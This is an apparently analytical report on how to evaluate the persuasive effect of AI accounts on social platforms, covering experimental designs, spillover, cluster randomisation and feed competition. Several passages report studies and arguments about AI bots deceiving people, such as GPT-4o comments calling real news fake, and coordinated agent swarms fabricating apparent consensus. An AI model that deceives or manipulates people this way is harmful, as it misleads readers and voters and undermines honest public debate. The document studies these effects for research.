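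There is little reason to expect automated likes to be spread evenly across posts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that networks of AI agents can like posts to make a view appear widely supported, and that platforms have little incentive to stop them because inauthentic accounts inflate the engagement figures that revenue depends on. Reddit does not publish who voted for a comment, so automated votes could account for part of the advantage that La Cava and colleagues found for machine-generated comments there.

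Engagement can fail to reflect a change in belief even when every like or share comes from a person. In *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences* (Lu, Lim and Yin, 2025), 176 Americans read comments on political news stories and judged whether the stories were real or fake. The control group saw three comments written by people. Everyone else saw the same three plus three comments or replies from GPT-4o bots, which argued that real stories were fake and fake ones were real. The bots made participants less accurate and less willing to share real news, but did not significantly change their willingness to share fake news. A researcher who tracked only the sharing of fake news would have missed both effects.

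### When others react to the evaluated AI

The two groups may no longer have the same background exposure once the evaluated AI starts posting. Schroeder and colleagues describe "swarms" of AI agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate, and adjust to engagement, human responses and signals from the platform. Such swarms could respond to the evaluated AI as a new and successful persuader.

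With two background messages, the measured effect was 0.75 points. If allied accounts reply to each of the AI's posts with two supporting messages, the treated group sees five messages, for a total shift of 5.81, and the difference grows to 1.31. If moderators instead notice the sudden activity and delete the two background messages from the treated threads but miss the AI's, the treated group sees one message and the control group still sees two. The difference is then 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, even though the AI is equally persuasive in all three cases.

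Whether 1.31 is an error depends on the question being asked. If the allied accounts would react the same way to a full launch, a platform should count their reaction among the effects of admitting the AI. A developer comparing two models should exclude it, because the extra messages reflect the allies' choices as well as the model's ability. A trial with a few hundred people may also go unnoticed, in which case it won't measure the reaction that a full launch would provoke.

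Some reactions also reach the control group, which is a form of interference. If opponents respond by posting more across the whole forum, support falls by a similar amount in both groups and the difference in means barely changes, even though the AI's arrival has hurt its own side. If other accounts copy the AI's best argument and post it everywhere, the control group becomes more supportive and the difference shrinks.

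People can also change their own background exposure. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), some participants in small online networks encountered a language-model bot that argued for the accurate answer to a question. When participants could later choose whom to follow, those in the treatment group tended to follow the bot and people whose views were close to the bot's. An effect measured after that would combine the bot's influence with the influence of the people they had chosen to follow.

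Schroeder and colleagues' article is an argument about what AI swarms could do, and it has no data on how often operators or moderators react to a new account. An evaluator can check for a reaction by recording what both groups see throughout the test. If the groups' background exposure was the same before the AI began posting but differs afterwards, someone has probably responded to the AI.

### Does each further message matter less?

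The response curve assumes that a third message has less effect than a second. It also assumes that messages are interchangeable, although three messages could be the same argument repeated, three different arguments from one account, or one argument from three accounts that seem independent.

The best-known evidence on plain repetition comes from a 2007 political science paper, *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. Dennis Chong and James Druckman showed people different combinations of arguments about limits on urban growth and about whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. They varied how strong the arguments were, how often they appeared, and whether people also saw opposing arguments. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people saw it. That fits the idea that the effect of repetition levels off quickly, at least when the repeated message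 adds nothing new.

The number of speakers can affect persuasion even when the arguments stay the same. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All three groups heard the same arguments in the same order and knew they were talking with AI. When the agents disagreed with them, people who talked with three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' side on a six-point scale, while people who talked with one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents produced no larger shift than three. On one of the two topics, the number of agents made no significant difference.

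Participants did not find the arguments more convincing when more agents made them. Among people whose agents disagreed with them, 32 percent found the arguments convincing with one agent, 27 percent with three and 36 percent with five. But the share who reported feeling pressure to agree rose from 3 percent with one agent to 12 percent with three and 20 percent with five. With about 30 people in each group, Song and colleagues could easily have missed a modest difference between three agents and five, but the result is hard to reconcile with a curve based only on the number of arguments.

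In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 participants each chat with three GPT-4o agents over four rounds, and varied how much the agents agreed with one another. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two supported. In the third, the two supporters switched to opposing the participant, one after the other. On factual questions, three opponents produced the largest and fastest changes of opinion, and a lone opponent produced the smallest and slowest. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent, so the factual result may not apply to a ballot measure.

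The experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement, however, because three opposing agents also send more opposing messages than one does. The clearest difference was in absolute change, which counts movement away from the agents as well as toward them. For change in a particular direction, the difference between the unanimous condition and the one with gradual conversions was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

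When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, Lee and Lee's participants often suspected them of coordinating and held more firmly to their original opinions. Others became more confident as they watched the agents converge, although agents changing sides is not in itself new evidence. The effect of a third message may therefore depend on whether the reader thinks an independent person wrote it.

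Lu and colleagues' news experiment shows that bots can still influence people who also see other comments. They measured truth discernment as the rate at which a participant labelled real stories as real, minus the rate at which they labelled fake ones as real. Bot comments lowered it by 0.61 standard deviations relative to the human comments alone, and bot replies lowered it by 0.73. But treated participants saw six messages and controls saw three, and nobody saw one or none, so the results don't show how the effect changes with the number of messages. The researchers had also chosen stories that people found hard to judge, which probably made participants more willing to rely on others.

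### Fabricated consensus

Schroeder and colleagues argue that many automated accounts acting together can make a position look like the majority view, which no single account can do. People often treat their peers' opinions as evidence of what is true or acceptable. That is reasonable when the peers formed their opinions separately, but a thousand accounts under one operator provide no more evidence than one. Readers who mistake them for a thousand people will give the message far too much weight.

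In that case, returns could rise. Suppose one message moves opinion by 0.5 points, two by 1.5 in total and three by 4, because with the third the view starts to look like a consensus. An evaluated AI that arrives third now adds 2.5 points, five times what it would achieve alone. Background exposure makes the AI look stronger instead of weaker, and a one-to-one survey understates its effect on the platform. Adding up separate tests now overstates the combined effect instead of understating it. Testing each of the three accounts by removing only that one would give an effect of 2.5 points every time, or 7.5 in total, although together they moved opinion by only 4.

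Chen and colleagues' description game provides some evidence of a threshold. They varied the share of AI agents in the group from zero to 75 percent and traced the words and underlying concepts in the final descriptions to people or agents. When a third of the members were agents, the agents contributed 61 percent of the words but only about 36 percent of the concepts, roughly their share of the group. When three-quarters were agents, every concept came from them. The final descriptions featured words such as "rabbit" and "sit" when an eighth of the members were agents, and words such as "triangle" and "square" when three-quarters were.

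The effect on agreement was less regular. Compared with all-human groups, final agreement was 8 percent higher when an eighth of the members were agents, 23 percent lower when a third were, and 14.5 percent lower when half were. When three quarters were agents, it was slightly above the all-human level. An evaluator who tested a platform at only one of these proportions could conclude that AI agents help a group agree or that they hinder it, depending on the proportion chosen.

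These agents reached a common position without being told to coordinate, because they used the same language model and described the shape in similar terms from the beginning. Independent campaigns could create an apparent consensus in the same way if they all run on the same model and it tends to produce certain arguments. But the participants were trying to match their partners and saw a score for how well they did, and probably few of them cared how to describe an abstract shape. People are under much less pressure to agree with strangers about a ballot measure, and have more reason to resist.

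Together, the experiments suggest that a second and third apparently independent voice can make a message much more persuasive, that the gain levels off soon afterwards, and that obvious coordination can turn people against the message. This picture is rough because the experiments used different tasks and mostly small samples. An evaluator who wants to correct for background exposure can't yet learn from the literature how persuasion changes with the number of voices, or even be sure whether to adjust the estimate up or down.

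### Do opposing campaigns cancel out?

Automated persuasion may still shift opinion when every side uses it, although opposing campaigns can partly offset each other. When Chong and Druckman gave people strong arguments from both sides, opinion tended to end up between the positions that either side would have produced alone. They concluded that competition changes the influence of such arguments without eliminating it. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), they found that the balance also depends on timing. When days or weeks separated the competing messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier message had faded. Two equally good campaigns may therefore not cancel each other out if one posts mainly in the last week before a vote.

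The campaigns would also have to reach the same people. Suppose two automated messages in favour of the measure reach half of the forum and two against it reach the other half. Under the diminishing-returns formula, support rises 4.5 points in the first half and falls 4.5 points in the second. Average support is unchanged, but the two halves are 9 points further apart. This could easily happen by accident if each campaign posts where it expects a friendly reception.

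How much a smaller campaign offsets a larger one depends on the shape of the response curve. Suppose a person sees three messages in favour and one against, and the opposing effects subtract. With diminishing returns, the three messages have an effect of 5.25 points and the one against has an effect of 3, so the smaller campaign cancels more than half of the larger one's effect. With the rising returns of the consensus example, the effects are 4 points and 0.5 points, so the smaller campaign cancels only an eighth.

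A single sceptical AI can weaken another AI's persuasive effect. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan talked with an AI that encouraged healthier eating. For some, a second AI joined as a fellow listener and either accepted the advice halfway through or stayed doubtful. Participants' attitudes changed 0.36 points less on a five-point scale when the second AI stayed doubtful than when there was no second AI. A second AI that was persuaded did not produce significantly more change than having none, even when it had first chatted amiably with the participant for five turns. A doubtful reply beneath the evaluated AI's message could therefore lower its measured effect more than an approving one would raise it.

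Schroeder and colleagues expect the contest to favour manipulators, because platforms often reward content that provokes outrage, fear or group loyalty, and well-meaning campaigns can't in good conscience use deception, impersonation or emotional exploitation. An advantage in reach is plausible, but an advantage in persuasion is less certain. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, instructing a model to use manipulative tactics often made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. The bot that promoted accurate beliefs in small networks was also influential, although 51 percent of the people in its networks reported having interacted with a bot, compared with 22 percent of controls. Impersonation may be the exception, because a campaign that labels its accounts as automated can't pass them off as a crowd of independent citizens. Even so, some of Song and colleagues'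 participants felt pressure to agree with AI agents they knew were AI.

Opposing campaigns can influence people even when their effects cancel. If everyone sees two automated messages for the measure and two against, and the effects cancel, average support is the same as it would be without them. But if a platform's new detector then catches only one side's accounts, support moves by 4.5 points.

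## What happens when influence spreads from person to person?

Interference, such as treated people repeating the AI's arguments to friends in the control group, distorts an experiment even on a platform with no other automated accounts. Researchers can't measure its size by watching which friends come to agree, because friends tend to be alike to begin with and often react to the same news. Taylor and Eckles (2017) argue in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that these two problems can substantially bias estimates based on observation alone, and that researchers need randomized interventions to get credible estimates.

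### The part of the effect that a simple comparison misses

A simple model of spillover adds one term for other people's treatment:

outcome = baseline + τ × own treatment + γ × share of contacts treated.

"Own treatment" is 1 for people who meet the AI and 0 for everyone else. τ (tau) is the direct effect, and γ (gamma) is the effect of having all of one's contacts treated instead of none. In this invented example, the baseline is 50 points, τ is 2 and γ is 1.5. These numbers replace the effects assumed earlier for the forum.

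If a coin toss assigns each person to treatment or control, about half of each person's contacts will be treated, whichever group that person is in. The treated then average 50 + 2 + 0.75 = 52.75, and the controls average 50 + 0.75 = 50.75. The difference in means is 2, which is τ. If everyone met the AI, the average would be 53.5, and if no one did, it would be 50, so the total effect is 3.5 points. The difference in means leaves out the 1.5 points due to spillover because spillover raises both groups equally.

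Treating more people doesn't help, because spillover raises both groups equally. If 90 percent of people meet the AI, spillover adds 1.35 points to each group, and the difference between them is still 2 points.

### When the estimate is too low and when it is too high

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that spillover will usually make experiments on social media understate effects. Its main example is a Facebook experiment across the United States that let users tell friends they had voted and showed them a count of other voters. The direct effect was 60,000 more votes, and social contagion among friends added 280,000. An analysis that measured only the direct effect would have reported less than a fifth of the total.

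The direction of the error depends on the sign of γ. If people use the AI's arguments to persuade their friends, γ is positive and the simple comparison is too low. If new converts put their friends off by being too insistent, γ is negative and the comparison is too high. With τ = 2 and γ = −1, the total effect is only 1 point, but the experiment's estimate is still 2. With γ = −3, full deployment would lower support by 1 point, but the estimate would still be a gain of 2.

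In *Network experimentation at scale*, Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) describe an overestimate at Facebook, where they worked. The company tested moving job advertisements with few applicants higher up the page, and counted applications to jobs that had none so far. These applications rose by 71.8 percent when the experiment randomised individual users, but by only 49.7 percent when it randomised whole commuting zones (areas within which people travel to work). When individual users were randomised, treated users often applied to a job with no applicants before control users did. A control user who then applied no longer counted as the first applicant, so the control group made fewer first applications than it would have without the experiment. Posts that compete for a place in a ranked feed can cause a similar error.

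It is reasonable to assume by default that experiments underestimate persuasion, since people who change their minds often tell others why. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues base their general rule on how social networks behave in theory, not on how often real experiments err in each direction, and they accept that overestimates occur. Karrer and colleagues expect many product changes to have too little spillover to matter. An evaluator therefore has to estimate γ instead of assuming its sign.

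### What the simple comparison still measures

Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, show that the result of an individually randomised test can have a clear meaning even if the evaluator has no data on who talks with whom. They define the expected average treatment effect as the effect of changing a person's own treatment on that person's outcome, averaged over all people and every assignment the experiment could have produced.

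In the linear model, this quantity is τ. It is less simple when friends' arguments make the AI's own message redundant, as in the earlier forum example. There, it was 2.5 points with half of the people treated, while the total effect was 4.

Sävje and colleagues prove that the difference in means approaches the expected average treatment effect as the sample grows, if average interference stays limited. The evaluator doesn't need to know what form the interference takes. The condition would fail if treating one person could noticeably change everyone's outcome, as might happen if the AI converted the forum's most popular writer.

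Even when the estimate is sound, its confidence interval may be too narrow, because the standard formulas leave out the extra variation that interference creates. Sävje and colleagues propose widening the interval according to the amount of interference. They also warn about assigning people in pairs. Suppose the evaluator pairs people who live together and are each other's only contact, then treats one member of each pair. The treated people average 52 because their contact is untreated, and the controls average 51.5 because theirs is treated. The difference is 0.5 points, a quarter of the direct effect.

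None of this recovers the total effect. According to Sävje and colleagues, Guillaume Basse and Edoardo Airoldi proved earlier that, under similar conditions, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the total effect as the sample grows, even if the researcher knows the network. Estimating it requires either a stronger assumption about how influence spreads or a different way of assigning treatment.

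### Weighting people by what reached them

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, make a stronger assumption. The evaluator chooses an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts all possible assignments into a few kinds of exposure for each person. One rule has three categories: the person and all their contacts are treated, none of them are, or some are and some aren't. The evaluator assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their category, so the 2<sup>7000</sup> possible lists of treated people on the forum reduce to three exposures. Comparing people in the first two categories then gives the total effect.

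A plain comparison of the fully treated and fully untreated categories would be biased, because people with few contacts are much more likely to end up in them. Suppose 1,600 people have one contact each, another 1,600 have three, and a coin toss decides each person's treatment. The chance that a person and all their contacts are treated is 1 in 4 with one contact and 1 in 16 with three. The fully treated category will therefore contain about 400 people with one contact and 100 with three, and so will the fully untreated category. If the total effect is 5 points for people with one contact and 2 for people with three, the true average is 3.5, but the comparison gives (400 × 5 + 100 × 2) / 500 = 4.4.

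Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each person's outcome by the probability of the exposure that person received. Each person with one contact counts 4 times, and each person with three contacts counts 16 times. Each group then has a total weight of 1,600 people, and the estimate is 3.5.

The evaluator knows the probabilities because they follow from the assignment procedure and the network. If the network is too large for an exact calculation, the evaluator can rerun the random assignment on a computer many times and count how often each person receives each exposure. Aronow and Samii calculate that if the rarest exposure has a probability of 0.0005, about 10,600 reruns keep the resulting bias below half a percent. They applied the method to an experiment on how an anti-conflict programme affected participants and their friends. Schools were chosen at random to host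 the programme, and students within those schools were then chosen to take part.

Weighting becomes impractical when people have many contacts. If each person has a 50 percent chance of being treated, someone with ten contacts has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being treated along with all ten. Very few such people will meet that condition, and each will count 2,048 times. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues proved in *Graph Cluster Randomization* (2013) that under individual assignment the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of contacts. An evaluator can instead count someone as fully exposed when, say, 80 percent of their contacts are treated. More people then qualify, but some bias returns if the remaining 20 percent also influence them.

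The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the mapping. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014) argue in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* that the usual mappings contradict the reason for expecting interference. If Ana's opinion affects Ben's, and Ben's affects Carla's, then Ana's treatment eventually affects Carla, who may never have met her. A mapping that includes only direct contacts misses this effect, and one that follows every chain soon includes the whole network.

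*A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) removes part of the difficulty by characterising the weights that give unbiased estimates of average outcomes without requiring the evaluator to specify an exposure mapping. But the weights still depend on the treatments in each person's neighbourhood, so the evaluator has to know who belongs to it. That may be hard to determine on a platform where anyone can read a public thread.

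### Randomising whole clusters

If the evaluator assigns connected people to the same group, full exposure becomes common. When a person and their ten contacts belong to two clusters, the chance that all eleven are treated is 1 in 4, compared with 1 in 2,048 if each person gets a separate coin toss. Ugander and colleagues called this design graph cluster randomisation.

The evaluator uses data from before the experiment to map who interacts with whom. An algorithm then divides the map into clusters with as few links as possible between them. The evaluator tosses a coin for each cluster to decide whether everyone in it meets the AI or no one does, then compares people's average outcomes in the treated and control clusters.

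Let *c* be the fraction of a person's contacts who belong to the same cluster. If half of the clusters are treated, a treated person's share of treated contacts is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, because everyone inside the cluster is treated and so are about half of the contacts outside it. A control's share is (1 − *c*)/2. The two differ by *c*, so the difference in means is

estimate = τ + γ*c*.

With τ = 2, γ = 1.5 and *c* = 0.8, the estimate is 3.2 points. This is much closer to the total effect of 3.5 points than the estimate of 2 points from individual randomisation. If there were no links between clusters, the estimate would equal the total effect.

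On real social networks, *c* is often much lower than 0.8. In *Detecting Network Effects*, Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues divided LinkedIn's hundreds of millions of users into equal clusters. With 1,000 clusters of about 44,000 people each, only 36 percent of links fell inside a cluster. With 10,000 clusters, 21 percent did. In one of Karrer and colleagues' Facebook experiments, the figure was about 40 percent. The table uses these fractions as the average person's *c*, along with the invented values of τ and γ. The fraction of all links that fall inside clusters can differ from the average person's *c* when some people have far more contacts than others.

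| What the evaluator randomises | *c* | Estimate (total effect = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 LinkedIn clusters | 0.21 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 LinkedIn clusters | 0.36 | 2.5 |
| Facebook clusters | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| Very tight clusters | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| Clusters with no links between them | 1 | 3.5 |

Eckles and colleagues proved that, in a linear model where nobody's treatment lowers anybody else's outcome, cluster randomisation never produces more bias than individual randomisation, however the evaluator draws the clusters. Badly drawn clusters reduce bias very little. In their simulations of 1,000-person networks, clustering helped most when a person's contacts also knew one another and when people influenced one another strongly. It also reduced bias and overall error more than restricting the analysis to people whose contacts mostly had the same treatment.

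The Facebook experiment with *c* near 0.4 gives a rough idea of how much a clustered test can still miss. It tested a new reply design that hid most of the emoji behind a single button on Stories, Facebook's short photo and video posts. Viewers with the new design sent about 24 percent fewer emoji replies, whether the experiment randomised individuals or clusters. But the individual test found no clear change in the number of emoji replies creators received, since viewers from both groups replied to the same creators. The clustered test found a 6.4 percent fall in replies received.

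Creators receive every emoji reply that viewers send, so a full launch should reduce replies sent and replies received by roughly the same percentage. If so, the clustered test recovered only about a quarter of the effect on creators, even less than *c* would suggest. It was still useful because it detected an effect in the right direction that the individual test had missed. It also found a small drop in the number of people posting Stories.

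When influence passes through several people, a clustered test misses a larger share of it at each step. Suppose the AI moves each person 2 points directly, and people then move half as far as their contacts do on average. If everyone meets the AI, the effect builds up as 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … and approaches 4 points. In a clustered test with *c* = 0.8, only 0.8 of each further step stays inside the cluster, so the estimate approaches 2 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 3.33. The test recovers two-thirds of the spillover, compared with four-fifths if influence stopped after one step. If the experiment ends after a few days, it may also miss later steps.

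### The price in precision

People in the same cluster tend to have similar opinions, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred people drawn from all over the platform. The design effect is the factor by which a clustered experiment needs more participants than an individually randomised one to be equally precise. It is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of people per cluster and ρ (rho), the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, clustering costs nothing. If everyone in a cluster has the same outcome, ρ is 1, and each cluster counts as one person. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives an example with 20 students per cluster and ρ = 0.05, where the design effect is 1.95 and the study needs almost twice as many students.

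Online clusters are usually much larger than classes. A test with 10,000 people in 100 clusters of 100, again with ρ = 0.05, has a design effect of 5.95 and is only as precise as an individually randomised test with about 1,680 people. Adding 90,000 people by making each cluster ten times as large would raise that figure only to about 1,960, while adding them in 900 more clusters of 100 would raise it to about 16,800.

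Most intracluster correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Political communities could be near or above the upper end, since people often join them because they already agree. Much of that similarity exists before the experiment, so the evaluator can reduce ρ by measuring the change in each person's opinion instead of their final opinion. Karrer and colleagues similarly adjust for each outcome's value before the experiment. In tests that randomised commuting zones, this reduced the standard error by more than 30 percent in some cases.

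Clustering is worthwhile only if it reduces bias more than it increases chance error. The table compares designs for the 10,000 people above, assuming τ = 2, γ = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 20 points. The combined error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| Design | Bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.55 |
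| Clusters with *c* = 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Clusters with *c* = 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.43 |

Tight clusters reduce the error by a third, while loose ones barely reduce it. If γ were only 0.5, individual randomisation would have a combined error of 0.64, lower than even the tight clusters' 0.98.

Larger clusters contain more of people's contacts, which reduces bias, but the platform can be divided into fewer of them, which reduces precision. Researchers disagree about whether clusters should be equal in size. Saveski and colleagues insisted on equal clusters, partly because a few large clusters of similar people could dominate one of the groups. Karrer and colleagues tested both kinds on a graph with about 2 billion nodes and 90 billion links and found that unequal clusters kept a much larger fraction of links within clusters at similar precision, as long as no single cluster held a substantial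 part of the population.

An evaluator can also build ego-clusters, each made up of one selected person and their direct contacts, and compare only the people at the centre. LinkedIn researchers developed this design, and *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that a later version of their algorithm produced a sample five times as large without making the clusters worse.

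### Testing for interference

Randomising whole clusters gives less precise estimates than randomising individuals, so it helps to know whether there is any spillover to remove. Saveski and colleagues test for it by running both designs at once. They divide a platform into clusters and randomly split the clusters into two sets. In one set they randomise individuals, and in the other whole clusters. Without spillover, both sets should give the same estimate apart from chance variation.

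In the linear model, the individual estimate is τ and the clustered estimate is τ + γ*c*, so they differ by γ*c*. With *c* = 0.8, the estimates would be 2 and 3.2. Dividing the difference of 1.2 by 0.8 recovers γ = 1.5, and adding that to the individual estimate gives the total effect of 3.5. This is an easy way to extrapolate to full deployment, but it relies on the linear model, and dividing by a small *c* magnifies chance errors. At *c* = 0.3, any error in the difference more than triples.

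LinkedIn ran the test twice in 2016 on changes to its feed-ranking algorithm. The first experiment covered 20 percent of users for two weeks and found no significant interference. The second covered 36 percent for four weeks and at first also found no significant interference (p = 0.26). When the researchers measured the change in each person's activity instead of its level, the p-value fell to 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence may be weaker than that, because the estimates and standard deviation published for the second experiment imply a p-value of about 0.57. The two figures differ perhaps because the researchers scaled the published numbers differently to keep the originals confidential.

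The clustered estimate was higher than the individual one in both experiments, as one would expect if active users give their contacts more to react to. But if more than a third of LinkedIn's users were barely enough to detect interference, a forum test with a few thousand people will often miss it. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator can ignore spillover.

*Exact P-values for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) introduces a test that works on data from an ordinary experiment after it has finished. The evaluator selects some "focal" people and keeps their treatments as they were. A computer then reassigns everyone else's treatment many times, using the original procedure. If other people's treatment has no effect, the focal people's outcomes would have been the same under every reassignment. The evaluator can therefore check whether the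 association between a focal person's outcome and the share of their contacts who were treated is unusually strong in the real data. If only 20 of 1,000 reassignments produce an association at least as strong as the real one, the p-value is 0.02.

The evaluator can test whether influence reaches friends of friends by also holding the treatments of direct contacts fixed. Other versions test whether weak ties matter, or whether it matters which contacts are treated and not just how many. These tests are valid for any network and sample size, although a small sample or a poor choice of focal people makes them less likely to detect interference. The evaluator could use them to check whether a proposed exposure mapping is too simple before anyone relies on it.

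### Varying the treated share

A clustered test measures the combined effect of a person's own treatment and their contacts' treatment. A legislator may need to know the two effects separately, for example to judge whether warning labels for people who talk with the AI would protect anyone else. Vaccine researchers had the same problem, because a vaccinated person also protects their neighbours. They addressed it by randomising twice, first assigning treatment to groups and then to individuals within them, as *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains.

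In the forum, the design randomly assigns each community a share of members to treat, then randomly selects that share of its members to meet the AI. The table uses the same τ and γ as before and assumes that all of a person's contacts are in their own community.

| Treated share | Average of treated people | Average of untreated people |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 50 |
| 20% | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| 80% | 53.2 | 51.2 |
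| 100% | 53.5 | none |

Comparing treated and untreated people in the same community gives the direct effect, which is 2 points whether 20 or 80 percent of the others are treated. Comparing untreated people across communities gives the spillover effect, which is 0.3 points at 20 percent and 1.2 points at 80 percent. Comparing the communities at 0 and 100 percent gives the total effect, which is 3.5 points.

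The statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran formally defined such effects for two-stage trials, and *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* sets out their definitions. The term "total effect" is easy to misread, because in this literature it usually means the difference between a treated person in a partly treated group and an untreated person in a comparison group. At a treated share of 80 percent, that difference would be 53.2 − 50 = 3.2 points.

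Testing several treatment shares also lets the evaluator check whether spillover grows linearly with the share of people treated. If people change their minds only once a view looks like the consensus, untreated people's views might barely change when 20 percent are treated but change a great deal when 80 percent are. The linear model would then be wrong, and so would any extrapolation from the lower share to full deployment.

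The design has been practical outside the laboratory. In *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, researchers in Honduras randomly assigned each village a "dosage", the share of households that would receive a health programme, and then chose the households. They assumed that households affect one another only within a village, and that the effect depends on how many households are treated, not which ones. Both assumptions are more doubtful on a forum, where many people belong to several communities and a popular moderator may influence more people than a hundred occasional readers.

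Measuring spillover also leaves fewer communities for estimating the total effect. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference*, show that a design better able to separate spillover from direct effects has less power to detect average effects. Suppose an evaluator has 200 communities. Assigning 100 to a share of 0 percent and 100 to a share of 100 percent gives the most precise simple comparison for the total effect. Assigning 50 to each of the four shares in the table halves the number of communities in that comparison and raises its standard error by about 41 percent.

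### How automated accounts weaken the clusters

Automated accounts make it harder to find clusters that contain most of the influence on their members, because an automated account can post in hundreds of communities, while a person might post regularly in three or four. Suppose 80 percent of people's human contacts belong to their own cluster, and 30 percent of all their contacts are automated accounts that post across the whole platform. Almost none of an automated account's audience is in any one cluster, so *c* falls to about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With τ = 2 and γ = 1.5, the clustered estimate falls from 3.2 to 2.84.

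This calculation assumes that automated accounts pass on the evaluated AI's arguments as readily as people do. Some automated accounts may do this deliberately, by copying whatever seems to work. Accounts that ignore the AI do not spread its influence between clusters, although they still contribute to background exposure.

Automated accounts can also change how an algorithm divides people into clusters. Suppose Ben has four human contacts in one cluster and three in another. A sensible algorithm would place him with the four. But if five automated accounts in the second cluster follow him, he has eight links there, and the algorithm will probably move him. The share of his human contacts inside his own cluster then falls from 57 to 43 percent. Even when automated accounts don't change the clusters, those that follow thousands of people make the network denser. Nandy, Basu and colleagues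 note in *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* that most existing methods perform worse as a network becomes denser.

The usual measure of clustering quality, the fraction of links inside clusters, may not show the distortion. Suppose there are 100,000 links between people, 40 percent of them inside clusters, and 200,000 links between automated accounts that follow one another. The algorithm easily puts all the automated accounts in their own cluster. Now 240,000 of the 300,000 links, or 80 percent, are inside clusters, although the share for links between people is still 40 percent.

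An evaluator who believed the 80 percent figure would underestimate the total effect. If *c* is really 0.4, the individual and clustered estimates for people are 2 and 2.6 points. Dividing the difference of 0.6 by 0.8 instead of 0.4 gives γ = 0.75 and a total effect of 2.75 points, but the true effect is 3.5. If the evaluator also mistakes the automated network for a large community of people, a single coin toss assigns all of its accounts to the same group, and the outcome of that toss can shift the whole result.

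The evaluator can take some precautions without identifying every automated account. The map can be based on what people do, such as writing replies and opening threads, instead of on follower lists, which automated accounts can easily inflate. When the algorithm forms the clusters, the evaluator can leave out accounts that post in dozens of communities, as long as those accounts stay in the calculation of *c*. Leaving them out of both would hide the influence they carry. On a site such as Reddit, existing communities may be better clusters than any an algorithm finds, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a field experiment there that used them.

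Karrer and colleagues suggest treating accounts with the same owner as a natural cluster. This works for a small campaign in one community, but a campaign that covers the whole platform can't be confined to a treated or control area. Clusters also go out of date as people form new ties. Accounts created after the evaluator forms the clusters belong to none of them, and an operator can open a thousand accounts overnight. Facebook can recompute its clusters weekly, but it has to stop all experiments that use the old ones before switching, since a change partway through would alter people's treatments.

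The most direct check is to count how often people in control clusters saw the evaluated AI's posts, or close copies of them, during the test. If people in treated clusters saw ten such posts on average and people in control clusters saw four, the experiment compared high exposure with moderate exposure, whatever the map predicted. Only the platform is likely to have records of these views. The count should include only views by people, which requires knowing which accounts are human.

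## What happens when accounts compete for a place in the feed?

Accounts can distort one another's results even when their readers never talk to each other, because a reader has time for only so many posts. Researchers have studied a similar problem in online marketplace experiments for years. A guest who books one flat on Airbnb doesn't book another for the same night, so a change that helps half of the flats takes guests from the other half. In a feed, readers correspond to buyers, accounts to sellers and posts to listings, and attention is scarce.

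### Ten accounts and 1,000 views

Suppose ten accounts share 1,000 views a day in proportion to a weight that the ranking algorithm gives each account. Each starts with a weight of 1 and gets 100 views. A new language model writes posts that the algorithm ranks higher, which doubles the weight of any account that uses it.

An evaluator upgrades five accounts chosen at random. The weights now add up to 15, so each upgraded account gets 1,000 × 2/15 = 133 views and each of the others gets 67. Comparing the two groups suggests that the new model doubles an account's views. But if the evaluator upgrades all ten, every account has the same share as before and gets 100 views, so the total effect on views is zero.

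The test is right about an operator who upgrades alone. If the other nine accounts stay the same, the upgraded account goes from 100 views to 182. Each of the ten operators therefore has a good reason to switch, but once they all have, none has gained any views.

The size of the error depends on how much of the competition is inside the experiment. Suppose the ten accounts belong to a larger feed with 10,000 views, where other posts have a combined weight of 90. Upgrading five accounts gives them 190 views each and leaves the other five with 95, so the estimated effect is 95 views per account. Upgrading all ten raises each from 100 views to 182, a total effect of 82, so the estimate is only 16 percent too high. The 818 extra views now come from the rest of the feed, and their effect on opinion depends on what they replace. They add political persuasion if they replace views of cat pictures,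 but may add very little if they replace views of another campaign for the same ballot measure.

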